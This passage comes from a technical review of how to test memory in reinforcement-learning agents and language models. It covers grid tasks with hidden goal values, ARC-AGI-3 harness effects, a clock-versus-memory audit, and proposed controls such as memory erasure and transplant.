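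The zeros show that none of these agents learned the task with the training they received. Because the scores are all the same, they don't show which memory is better. They could also hide partial success, since an episode counts only if the agent completes all three rounds. An agent that completed each round with probability 0.15 would succeed in about 0.3% of episodes, which rounds to 0.00. But the three-round requirement can't fully explain the zeros. If the LSTM completed each round as often as it solved the trivial version, its success rate would be 0.52³, or about 14%.

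A useful control would be an agent trained with all the cubes visible at every step. If it also scored 0, the problem would lie in navigation or training, and the task would not measure memory. If it succeeded, the experimenters could withhold the updates for gradually longer periods and see where each agent begins to fail.

In both Endless T-Maze and Color-Cubes, the agent is told what the new target is. It has to replace its old answer, but it never has to infer from a lower-than-expected reward that the old answer is wrong. An agent could therefore solve either task without receiving reward as an input.

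### ColorGrid

*ColorGrid* (2025) introduces a task in which the good colour changes and only one of two agents, the leader, is told which colour is good. The other agent, the follower, has to infer it from the leader's behaviour, much as agents in Goal Cycle can learn the order from experts. The agents move around a 32×32 grid in which 10% of the cells contain blocks of three colours, one of which is good at any time. In the standard version, collecting a good block earns +1 and any other block −1, and both agents share the rewards. Each collected block reappears in a random empty cell.

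The follower sees the whole grid, so the good colour is the only thing hidden from it. Its network includes an LSTM but has no reward input, so the blocks it collects itself give it no information about which colour is good.

At each step, the program redraws the good colour with probability 1/32. One redraw in three picks the same colour again, so the colour changes on about 2% of steps, or once every 48 steps on average. If the follower sees the leader collect a green block, green is still good k steps later with probability

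⅓ + ⅔(31/32)ᵏ,

assuming the leader made no mistake. With rewards of +1 and −1, collecting a green block is worthwhile as long as this probability is above ½, which is the case for 43 steps. The follower rarely has to rely on such old information. About one cell in thirty contains a good block, so a competent leader will usually collect the next one within five steps.

A very simple memory is therefore enough to do well. One of *ColorGrid*'s baselines is an untrained follower that takes the shortest path to the nearest block of the colour the leader last collected. It clearly outscored every trained follower in the comparison.

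*ColorGrid* trained followers with PPO beside an expert leader whose weights no longer changed. The experiment used three sets of rewards, with one training run for each:

| Good block | Wrong block | Random block, on average | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | +0.67 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | 0 | To collect good blocks more often than wrong ones |
| +1 | −1 | −0.33 | To avoid all blocks |

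In the first and last rows, the follower behaved as an agent should if it knows nothing about the good colour. It learned to use the leader's behaviour only when random collecting was worth exactly 0, and even then it kept making mistakes. In that case, collecting blocks indiscriminately or avoiding them all earns nothing extra, so the follower can increase its reward only by telling the colours apart.

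The next experiment shows that hidden information wasn't the only obstacle. Both agents were told the good colour at every step, with rewards of +1 and −1. These are their total rewards over 128 steps, averaged over three training runs:

| Penalty during training | With colour prediction | Without colour prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in stages | 48.8 | 32.8 |
| Full from the start | −0.7 | −1.0 |

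When the full penalty applied from the start, the agents learned to avoid blocks, even though they had nothing to infer or remember. They still had to learn what the colour signal in their input meant by collecting blocks, and the early penalties discouraged them from doing so. In the staged version, wrong blocks carried no penalty for the first 4 million of 80 million training steps, and the penalty reached its full size at 10 million. Colour prediction, an extra training objective that requires the network to predict the good colour, helped most when blocks were scarce. With blocks in only 5% of the cells, agents trained without it stopped collecting as soon as the penalty began to rise.

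The staged penalty did not solve the version with a hidden colour. The follower explored while wrong blocks carried no penalty, then stopped collecting once the penalty rose. It had apparently not learned by then to use what it observed, unlike the experts in Goal Cycle, which also trained with a rising penalty. A follower that had first trained with full information did better than one that started from random weights.

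Changes in the good colour probably contributed little to these failures. *ColorGrid* compared switching probabilities of 0, 25%, 50% and 75% per step and found no significant difference in reward. At 25%, the leader's last choice is useful for only two steps, even to a perfect follower, whereas at 0 it stays valid for the whole episode. A follower that used the leader's choices should have done much better when the colour never changed, so the similar scores suggest that it had not learned to use them.

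## Language models in grids whose goals are not disclosed

The follower in *ColorGrid* had to learn from scratch what to store in its LSTM. A language model can play the red and blue grid without any training on it. At each step, a program adds the contents of the window to the prompt as text or an image, along with the last reward, and the model replies with a move. The earlier steps usually stay in the prompt, so after ten episodes of fifty steps it has 500 entries, and perhaps only one line near the top shows that stepping on red gave −1. The model has to find that line among hundreds of others and use it to choose a move, but it doesn't have to compress the fact into a fixed-size memory state.

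A language model also starts with expectations about what colours and objects mean. In a grid with a red and a green goal, it may head for green before it has any evidence. If a fair coin toss decides which goal is good, this preference does no harm on the first visit, but it can slow learning afterwards. Suppose the good goal gives a reward three times out of four and the bad one only once in four. An agent that starts with even odds should switch after a single unrewarded visit to green. An agent that starts out 90% sure that green is good is still 75% sure after one unrewarded visit and undecided after two, so it needs a third before it prefers red. Its repeated visits to green look like forgetting to an observer.

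### Separating memory, reading and expectations

The simplest control is to delete the history from the prompt and leave only the current window, which makes the model a memory-free baseline. Rentschler and Roberts did nearly this when they cut Llama's context to 32 tokens. An experimenter can also delete only the rewards from the history, which should reduce the model's choices to chance unless something else reveals the values.

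If a model with the full history chooses badly, the experimenter can repeat the decisive line just before the choice. An improvement would mean that the model had the information but failed to find or use it. *DiG-bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison by having models play whole games with and without the rules. A model that loses even when given the rules has some problem besides discovering them.

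If the program deletes the history and lets the model carry forward only, say, fifty words of its own notes, the model has to select what will matter later, as a recurrent network does. To measure the model's prior expectations about the colours, the experimenter can swap the colours' values or replace their names with invented words. If the model does better when green is good than when red is good, the difference comes from those expectations.

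Presenting a grid as text also introduces reading errors. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to walk around a block of lava, which was always visible on a map made of characters. The agent went below the lava and moved right, but it miscounted its column, turned upwards too early and ended the episode with a reward of −55. In a grid with hidden goal values, the same mistake would look like a forgotten penalty, so experimenters should also test the model with everything visible.

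### A grid with unexplored cells hidden

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked whether a language model's moves and internal activations fit the pursuit of a goal. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a map as text, with one token per cell, and chose one move at a time. In the main experiments, the map showed the whole grid, partly to keep memory and exploration from affecting the results.

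On 7×7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids and 66.6% in mazes without loops. The model therefore made many mistakes on large or complicated maps even when nothing was hidden from it.

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model often acted sensibly on an imprecise map of the grid. Some of these matches must be coincidences, though, because two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal in an open grid, so many wrong moves will look right on an incorrect map by chance.

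In another experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

In a further test, they hid unexplored cells behind asterisks. The model could see up to three cells away unless a wall blocked the view, and every cell it had seen stayed on the map. The goal would appear as a G once it came into view. The prompt also included the model's past positions and moves and the full conversation. Only the goal's location was unknown, so the test measured search and memory for places, not memory of the goal's value.

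GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Raising its reasoning effort didn't help, and neither did leaving its earlier reasoning in the prompt. It reasoned almost entirely about its next step and hardly ever about its past moves. The larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely mentioned backtracking either. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but otherwise made the same mistakes.

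Forgetting in the usual sense can't explain why the model walked towards dead ends, because the map in its current prompt still showed them. It must have misread the map or failed to use it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to mazes, but they give no success rates for this test and leave the setting to future work. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result is weak evidence about what language models can do now.

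### Finding a reward in an unknown place

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to Dark Treasure Rooms, since the model observes only its own coordinates and has to find a reward in the grid. When the reward was always in the same place, the models reached it in few moves. When its place varied, their performance fell sharply, especially with the least specific of three prompts. Even with explicit instructions, they searched the same areas again, so they seem not to have used the record of where they had been. The reward's location is hidden in this task, but the model doesn't have to choose between good and bad goals.

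A grid with an undisclosed goal can measure whether a model learns from one attempt to the next only if the experimenter keeps the reward in the same place for several episodes before drawing a new task. In one of the grids in *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025), the program moves the reward every episode and never tells the agent where it is. That grid can test how well a model searches, but what the model finds in one episode doesn't help it in the next.

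There is little evidence on language models and hidden goal values. A direct test would use the two-goal grid, choose the good colour by a new coin toss for each task, and measure how often the model picks that colour on its first visit, its second and so on. The largest set of results concerns a different kind of hidden goal.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 handmade video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent receives no instructions and is not told the objective in advance. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes the agent's input as a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. Twenty-five of the games are public, 55 are for tests by the organizers and 55 are for a competition.

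The agent sees the whole screen at every step, so it has much less to remember about places than an agent with a three-by-three window. As in XLand-MiniGrid, it isn't told the rules or the goal. The levels of a game are somewhat like a series of episodes, because rules from early levels return in later ones. But each level is a new and harder puzzle, so the agent can't repeat an old path. This also makes learning hard to measure, since an agent that has learned a lot may still need more actions on level 4 than on level 1.

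*Schema* (2026) gives the scoring formula. If a game has L levels and the agent completes the first k, its score is

min( Σ l , Σ l · min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) ) / (1 + 2 + … + L),

where both sums run from l = 1 to k, aₗ is the number of actions the agent took on level l, and hₗ is the number in a baseline from people playing for the first time. Later levels count for more. Take a game with six levels, whose weights add up to 21. An agent that completes the first three at the human pace scores 6/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 7%, and even completing all six levels at that pace earns only 25%. An agent that has to rediscover the same rule on every level therefore loses most of its score, even if it always succeeds in the end.

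People also lose many points under the formula. They can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones.

### Early failures

The first models tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for. The models also mistook the new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply.

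Sometimes a model completed a level but learned the wrong lesson from it. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but it kept its theory and never recovered. This mistake is unlikely in the two-goal grid, where a reward on red has only one sensible interpretation. In ARC-AGI-3, many theories fit a single success, so an agent can remember the success perfectly and still explain it wrongly.

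### What the model keeps between moves

OpenAI found in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that low scores also reflected the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. At one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold about 42 screens, but one of the Opus 4.7 runs discovered an important rule only at step 227.

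OpenAI then ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept and with older messages summarized instead of deleted. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The weights were the same, so the model improved because it had better access to its own past. OpenAI reports a score only for both changes together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping its conclusions and how much from keeping its observations.

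According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes two set-ups. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. Comparing the two set-ups approximates the control that limits notes.

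ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives scores on the semi-private games for several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (notes) | Provider Adapter (reasoning kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When GPT-6 Astra kept only its notes, it did much better if it reasoned longer, perhaps because it could work out again what it had lost or because it wrote better notes. Reasoning longer made no difference when its earlier reasoning was kept, but those scores were close to 100% and had little room to improve. ARC Prize found that the model took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model described the games in its own compact shorthand, including logical rules for how they worked, which would make good notes.

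Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores that ARC Prize released in December:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 2.5 points apart when they keep their reasoning and 20.5 points apart when they have only notes. A ranking by the Standard harness therefore probably depends a good deal on what each model writes in its notes.

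Neither harness removes memory altogether. To measure how much a model gains from experience, an experimenter could start it on the fourth level of a game with no record of the first three, and compare its number of actions with that of a model that had played them. This would hold the level's difficulty constant.

### Searching the record with code

A complete record is most useful if the model checks its ideas against it. Zeng and colleagues have the model write the rules of a game as a computer program, compare the program's predictions with everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% with the official harness. Part of the increase comes from rerunning every game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and keeping the better result.

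ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists related designs. Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, logs every screen and requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent acts on it. Tycho, by Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, keeps one growing conversation per game and can have a separate component build a testable model of the game. It scored 100% on the public games. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives the model its full history to search with code, as Faisal reports.

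Code makes it easier to find a fact in a long record. In the two-goal grid, the model could run a one-line search for the last nonzero reward to learn which colour is good, however many steps ago it received that reward. It would still have to visit a goal first and then think of running the search.

### Training across episodes

Training language models over several episodes on the same task can improve their exploration, at least in mazes without traps, such as the one in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*.

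*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates exploration from the task, somewhat as First-Explore does. The agent explores until it judges that it has seen enough, then writes notes on how its actions change the environment, where to find information and which clues to trust. In a grid with traps, such an agent could accept penalties while exploring and avoid the traps afterwards, if its notes included their locations.

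A language model can explore quite well in ARC-AGI-3 without a policy trained for exploration. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a competition system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. They record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the conversation outgrows the context. The system has no learned exploration policy, and its weights are never trained on the test games. One of the selected submissions did use weights from further reinforcement learning, but Frieder credits the score to many design choices together, so the score doesn't show how much that training helped the agents explore.

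## What a high score shows: separating memory from clocks, size and luck

Experiments in small grids usually isolate memory by training a recurrent agent and a memory-free baseline on the same task. Researchers conclude that memory helped if the recurrent agent scores higher, but the two agents often differ in other ways. The recurrent agent usually has more weights, can count its steps, and may have had luckier training runs.

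*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) examined one such result in detail. The task comes from XLand-MiniGrid, but without the hidden rules. A 7×7 grid contains a red ball and a green key, and the agent has to pick up the ball within 32 steps. The agent sees only the 5×5 cells in front of it. Picking up the ball at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/32 and ends the episode, while running out of time earns 0.

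Over 30 pairs of training runs, an LSTM agent found the ball on 84.0% of the test maps, and a memory-free network found it on 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead in 29 pairs and tied in the other, so luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. Remembering what it had seen may have helped the LSTM, since the ball is often out of view. But the LSTM also had almost four times as many weights, and its memory state let it keep track of time, either of which could have helped.

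### A memory-free network with a clock

Reveron-Fonseca then trained a wider range of agents, some of which received the time as an extra input, t/32. The final test used 64 new maps that no agent had seen:

| Agent | Clock input | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | no | 95.0% |
| Memory-free, same size as the LSTM | yes | 91.7% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | yes | 91.5% |
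| Memory-free, small | yes | 90.7% |
| Memory-free, sees its last four views | yes | 74.2% |
| LSTM with its state erased at every step | no | 67.0% |
| Memory-free, same size as the LSTM | no | 65.1% |
| Memory-free, small | no | 61.9% |

The LSTM's lead over a memory-free network of the same size shrank to 3.3 points once that network was given the time. Before the experiment, Reveron-Fonseca had set 15 points as the smallest lead that would count as evidence of memory.

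The erased LSTM is a reset control. It has the same weights and training algorithm as the ordinary LSTM, but the program sets its memory state to zero before every step, in both training and testing. It scores 28 points lower than the ordinary LSTM. Adding only a clock input raises its score by 24 points, so the ordinary LSTM seems to need its state mainly to track time, rather than to remember what it has seen.

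Reveron-Fonseca supports this with a probe, a linear formula fitted to predict the current step from the LSTM's memory state. It explained 84% of the variation on maps not used in the fitting. The same method explained 52% for an untrained LSTM, whose state drifts as inputs arrive, and none from the current view alone.

On the ten training seeds that all the agents shared, the LSTM scored 34 points higher than the small memory-free network. Greater width accounts for 9% of this gap and a clock for 78%. The remaining 13% is the LSTM's advantage over the wider network with a clock, and it could reflect memory of the scene or just a better clock. The first two shares depend somewhat on the order of the steps. If we add the clock before the width, the clock accounts for 84% and the width for 3%.

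The agent that saw its last four views did worse than a network of similar size that had the same clock but saw only one view. The extra views can't have removed information, so they must have made training harder. A low score for an agent with some memory is therefore weak evidence that the memory was useless.

### Why the time is worth knowing

Suppose the agent needs three more steps to pick up the ball. It will earn a reward of 0.86 if it is now at step 2, but only 0.16 if it is at step 27. If the view is the same both times, a critic without a clock must give both situations the same value, about 0.5 if they are equally common. When the agent picks up the ball at step 30, it receives less than the critic predicted, so training makes the successful move less likely.

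Reveron-Fonseca suggests this explanation but didn't test it with a reward that stays constant over time. A clock could also help the policy directly. An agent with neither memory nor a clock has the same probabilities for its next move whenever it faces empty floor, but a clock would let it follow a routine, such as turning around during the first few steps and then walking on. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the clock only to the critic.

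### The goal was always the red ball

In this study, the red ball was the goal in every episode, so every agent could store that fact in its weights. The only useful things to remember about the scene were where the agent had been and what it had seen there. The results therefore concern memory for search and don't show whether an LSTM can remember which of two goals is good.

In the two-goal grid, a clock can't replace memory for goal values, because the time is the same whichever colour is good. (The exception is a clock that runs through the whole series in a grid where only the good goal ends an episode, because the next episode's starting time then depends on the goal values.) A clock can still raise the total reward. If there is no penalty and a clock helps a memory-free agent make eight visits instead of five, its average total rises from 2.5 to 4, although it still picks the good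 goal only half the time. Researchers should therefore report the share of visits to the good goal as well as the total reward.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

Two agents trained in the same way can end up with quite different scores. Reveron-Fonseca estimates how many pairs of runs are needed to detect a true gap δ with the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the gap from one pair to the next. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. In the red-ball task, the gap had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a gap of 20 points takes 3 pairs, one of 10 points takes 11, and one of 5 points takes 43. By the same formula, five pairs are enough only for gaps of about 15 points or more. Many of the comparisons in earlier sections rest on five runs or fewer.

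Judging each run as a success or failure requires far more runs. Reveron-Fonseca counted the task as learned when an agent reached at least 75% success in two consecutive checks. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM runs learned the task and none of the memory-free runs did. But when Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved networks with new random numbers for their moves, the result changed for 8 of the LSTM runs. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task would take 93 pairs.

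The choice of maps is another source of luck. On the same 64 maps, 21 pairs are enough to estimate the gap to within 5 points. Estimating it that closely for maps in general would need 178 pairs, because some maps are much harder than others. Testing on more maps is more efficient in that case.

### Comparing with a better-informed agent

Memory can improve a score only if hidden information is lowering it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* applies this criterion to its suite of tasks, POBAX. A task is "memory improvable" if an agent that receives more information about the state scores higher than one that receives less, with other factors roughly equal. Without this gap, a recurrent agent that beats the baseline probably does so for a reason other than memory.

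Tao and colleagues found cases of this in simulated robots. They gave recurrent agents only the positions of a robot's joints and gave memory-free agents the velocities as well. For two of the robots, the recurrent agents still scored higher. Remembering past positions can at best recover the missing velocities, so the lead must come from another advantage of the recurrent network. Scores also depended on network width and on how many copies of the environment ran in parallel during training, so Tao and colleagues fix both for each task.

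All the tasks kept for POBAX gave the same ranking as RockSample. The three methods with memory scored above the memory-free baseline and below the better-informed agent. We would expect this if memory makes up for part of the missing information. In RockSample, though, the better-informed agent used a recurrent network, because it learned better with one, and the memory-free baseline did not. Part of the gap between those two may therefore come from the type of network.

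In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of hiding information from the other effects of giving an agent memory. Each game has a fully visible version and a partly hidden one. The Observability Gap is how much worse an agent with memory scores on the hidden version than on the visible one. The Memory Bias is the difference in score between agents with and without memory on the visible version, where there is nothing to remember. This bias differed between seven memory designs, so a ranking by score alone mixes memory with other effects. In the two games where they varied memory size, larger memories tended to narrow the gap but worsen the bias.

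They also found that an agent can be sensitive to its past even when the past is irrelevant to the task. In the visible games, only the current image matters, but the networks' value estimates also depended on images from much earlier in the episode.

Reveron-Fonseca planned a fully visible version of the red-ball task but didn't run it. The LSTM would probably have kept some of its lead there, because knowing the time helps even when the ball is visible. That remaining lead would count as Memory Bias. POBAX's criterion could not have revealed the clock, since it shows only that hidden information matters, not what a particular agent stores.

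A test with hidden goal values needs at least two better-informed agents for comparison. An experimenter could show one the whole map and tell the other which colour is good. Comparing the tested agent with the first would show how much it loses by not knowing where the goals are, and comparing it with the second would show how much it loses by not knowing what they are worth.

### Classifying the memory a task requires

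Two tasks can both require memory and still test different abilities. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) draws two distinctions. The first is between declarative memory, where the agent uses information within a single episode in a single environment, and procedural memory, where it carries skills across episodes or environments. The second divides declarative memory by comparing ξ, the distance between an event and the decision that depends on it, with K, the number of steps the agent can process at once (its context length). Short-term memory is enough if ξ is at most K, but the agent needs long-term memory if ξ is larger.

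Whether a task requires short-term or long-term memory depends on the agent as well as the task. In the example from the first section, the agent touches red at step 12 and chooses at step 40. A transformer with a context of 50 steps needs only short-term memory to make that choice. An LSTM processes one step at a time, so its context length K is 1 and it needs long-term memory.

Mixed delays can hide a failure of long-term memory. Cherepanov and colleagues tested a transformer with a context of 14 steps in MiniGrid-Memory, the maze with a cue and two candidate goals. The agent had a high success rate when the delay ξ varied between 7 and 22, but failed when ξ was always 22. In the two-goal grid, the delay between visits varies with the positions of the goals, so experimenters should report accuracy separately for short and long delays.

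Training on long delays can also change which agent looks better. In a T-maze, a transformer succeeded only in corridors that fitted into its context, while an LSTM trained on shorter corridors could still remember the cue in longer ones. But the LSTM's performance collapsed when it was trained on corridors of 600 or 900 steps, while the transformer still did well.

The division into declarative and procedural memory fits hidden goal values less well. "Red is good" is a fact about the current task, while the habit of trying a goal and acting on the result is a skill. But the definition depends on the number of episodes, so using that fact counts as procedural memory once the agent needs it after a reset. If we treat the whole series as one long episode, as RL² does when it keeps its memory state, the same behaviour counts as declarative.

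### What trained networks store

A network can carry information without having learned to do so. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent units at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them. In one test, the agent sees a single bit and has to report it after a delay. A frozen GRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, as did a trained one. A frozen LRU, a simpler recurrent design, managed 256 steps, compared with 512 for a trained one. Over 18 other settings, the frozen LRU averaged 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, while the frozen GRU reached 89% of the trained GRU's score.

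A high score can therefore show that the policy uses its memory state without showing that the network learned what to store there. For the same reason, probe results need to be compared with those from an untrained network, as in the clock audit.

Alver and Precup tested whether the memory state serves as a belief about the task. Besides the two levers, they used a corridor in which only one end gives a reward. The agent sees its position and has two episodes to use what it finds out, so the task resembles the two-goal grid with no penalty. RL² learned to search for the good end in the first episode and walk straight to it in the second. As with the levers, a second agent that was given the task's identity instead of its memory state behaved the same way, and both averaged 15.5 steps to the goal.

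The clock audit used the same design, in which Reveron-Fonseca erased the LSTM's state and gave it the time instead. In both cases, returning one piece of information restores most or all of the lost performance. This shows that the information is enough for that level of performance, but the original network may store more, because the second agent trained separately.

Alver and Precup point to some further evidence for the belief interpretation. Humplik and colleagues had given RL² the output of a separate network that estimated the belief, and RL²'s final behaviour didn't change, as we would expect if its memory state already contained a good estimate.

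A more direct test compares the memory state with the correct belief. Humplik and colleagues explain that the belief is the right standard because an optimal agent needs only the current state and its belief about the task to choose its next action. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) uses tasks small enough to calculate this belief exactly, such as a choice between two levers. It maps between the network's states and the beliefs in both directions, and measures how much the states and the resulting outputs differ. The match was closer when the network also had to predict what it would observe next. Ordinary RL² may therefore store information in a form that differs from a belief, even on simple tasks.

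Locations can also be read from an agent's memory. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that keeps up to 32 recent steps in full and a short summary of everything before them. They tested it over repeated attempts in Dark Key-to-Door, the task with an invisible key and door. A linear formula recovered the key's row and column well from the summary, but was less accurate for the door. They note that this shows the summary contains the information, but not that the agent uses it.

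### Controls for hidden goal values

To find out whether an agent uses what it has learned about goal values, an experimenter has to change its experience or its memory and watch where it goes next. Consider three agents in the two-goal grid, with new goal positions in every episode. One remembers the goal values and acts on them correctly 90% of the time. Another knows the time and searches well but remembers no values. The third sees an unintended clue to the current values, which it reads correctly 90% of the time. Reasoning from the rules of the grid gives these shares of visits to the good goal:

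| Visit | Remembers values | Clock or search only | Sees a clue | Test run so far with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of the series | 50% | 50% | 90% | Levers, hidden places |
| Later ones | 90% | 50% | 90% | Levers, hidden places |
| First after erasing the memory state | 50% | 50% | 90% | Hidden places |
| First after an unannounced swap of the values | 10% | 50% | 90% | Hidden places |
| First after a transplant from a task with opposite values | 10% | 50% | 90% | Hidden places |

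The last column refers to tests of the same kind, whose numbers differ from those in the table.

Experimenters can compare visits before and after the first outcome without changing the experiment, as long as they record each visit. Alver and Precup's agents showed the expected pattern with their two levers. In Dark Key-to-Door, agents with memory reached the door in about 15% of first attempts and more than 80% of ninth attempts, while the success rate of an agent without a lasting summary hardly changed.

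When the task tests memory for goal values, the experimenter should also score series that begin with a reward separately from those that begin with a penalty. An agent that always returns to the last colour it touched is right every time after a reward and wrong every time after a penalty, so it averages 50% even though it isn't guessing. By the usual calculation for proportions, distinguishing a true rate of 60% from guessing requires about 200 independent tasks, with one later visit counted from each.

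Some agents avoid the goals, leaving no visits to compare. The experimenter could then place the agent on one of the two goals at the start of the series and let it see the reward. If it goes to the good goal afterwards, its memory works and the problem is exploration. This test is still a proposal, but Rentschler and Roberts did something similar when they filled their agent's memory with random episodes before each test.

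Erasing the memory state between the first outcome and the next visit should reduce the agent to guessing. When Wang, Xue and colleagues cleared the summary at regular intervals, its benefit disappeared in all four of their tasks. But in a card-counting task, the agent then did worse than one trained without a summary, so erasing can disrupt an agent in ways beyond forgetting. *MemJev* (2026) uses a milder version, clearing a robot's memory state at every decision and rebuilding it from the last eight images, so the robot loses only older information.

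In the two-goal grid, the best time to erase the agent's memory state is the start of the second episode. An RL² agent begins every series with a blank memory state, so erasing it then creates a situation close to one the agent met in training. The agent should choose a goal blindly, as on its first visit, and recover after the next reward. Nobody seems to have run this test on a trained agent with hidden goal values.

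Swapping the values midway can push the agent's score below 50%, which neither a clock nor better search can do. An agent that remembers correctly will head for the goal that used to be good and receive a penalty, which signals that it should switch. If it chooses correctly straight after the swap, it must have another source of information. If it doesn't switch after the penalty, the result is harder to interpret, because it may never have needed to switch in training.

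The evidence so far comes from tasks that hide locations. When Wang, Xue and colleagues moved the key and door every 500 steps without clearing the memory, their agent reached the door at least once in 34% of the later layouts. The other agents that carried their memory over reached it in at most 15%. An agent without a lasting summary reached it in 72%, but couldn't repeat its success. The old information probably misled the agents that kept it. In ColorGrid, the values do change midway, but the follower has to learn the good colour from the leader.

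A transplant replaces the agent's memory state with one from another task. When Wang, Xue and colleagues gave the agent another task's summary in Dark Key-to-Door, it went to that task's key cell first far more often than it did with its own summary or a blank one. The transplanted information misled it, so it also reached fewer doors over the rest of the task than an agent whose summary they had cleared once.

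Researchers have done similar memory swaps with robots that have to remember a target. In *T4CT* (2026), the robot has to reach for one of five coloured cubes after seeing a cue. The experiment pairs each of 78 images with the memory from its own episode and with memories from four others, one for each of the other colours. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) warns that a change in the robot's next movement does not show that memory is guiding it, because the robot may still go to the same target. The experiment therefore follows the robot's later behaviour and also reinserts the robot's own history, to check whether replacing the history is itself disruptive.

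The transplant has only been proposed for hidden goal values, not tested. The two tasks should have the same layout, with the agent in the same cell at the same step, so that the memory states differ as little as possible apart from the goal values. A second transplant, from a task with the same good colour, should leave the agent's choices unchanged. With a transformer, the experimenter also has to replace any recent steps that show the first outcome, because the agent could otherwise read the answer from them.
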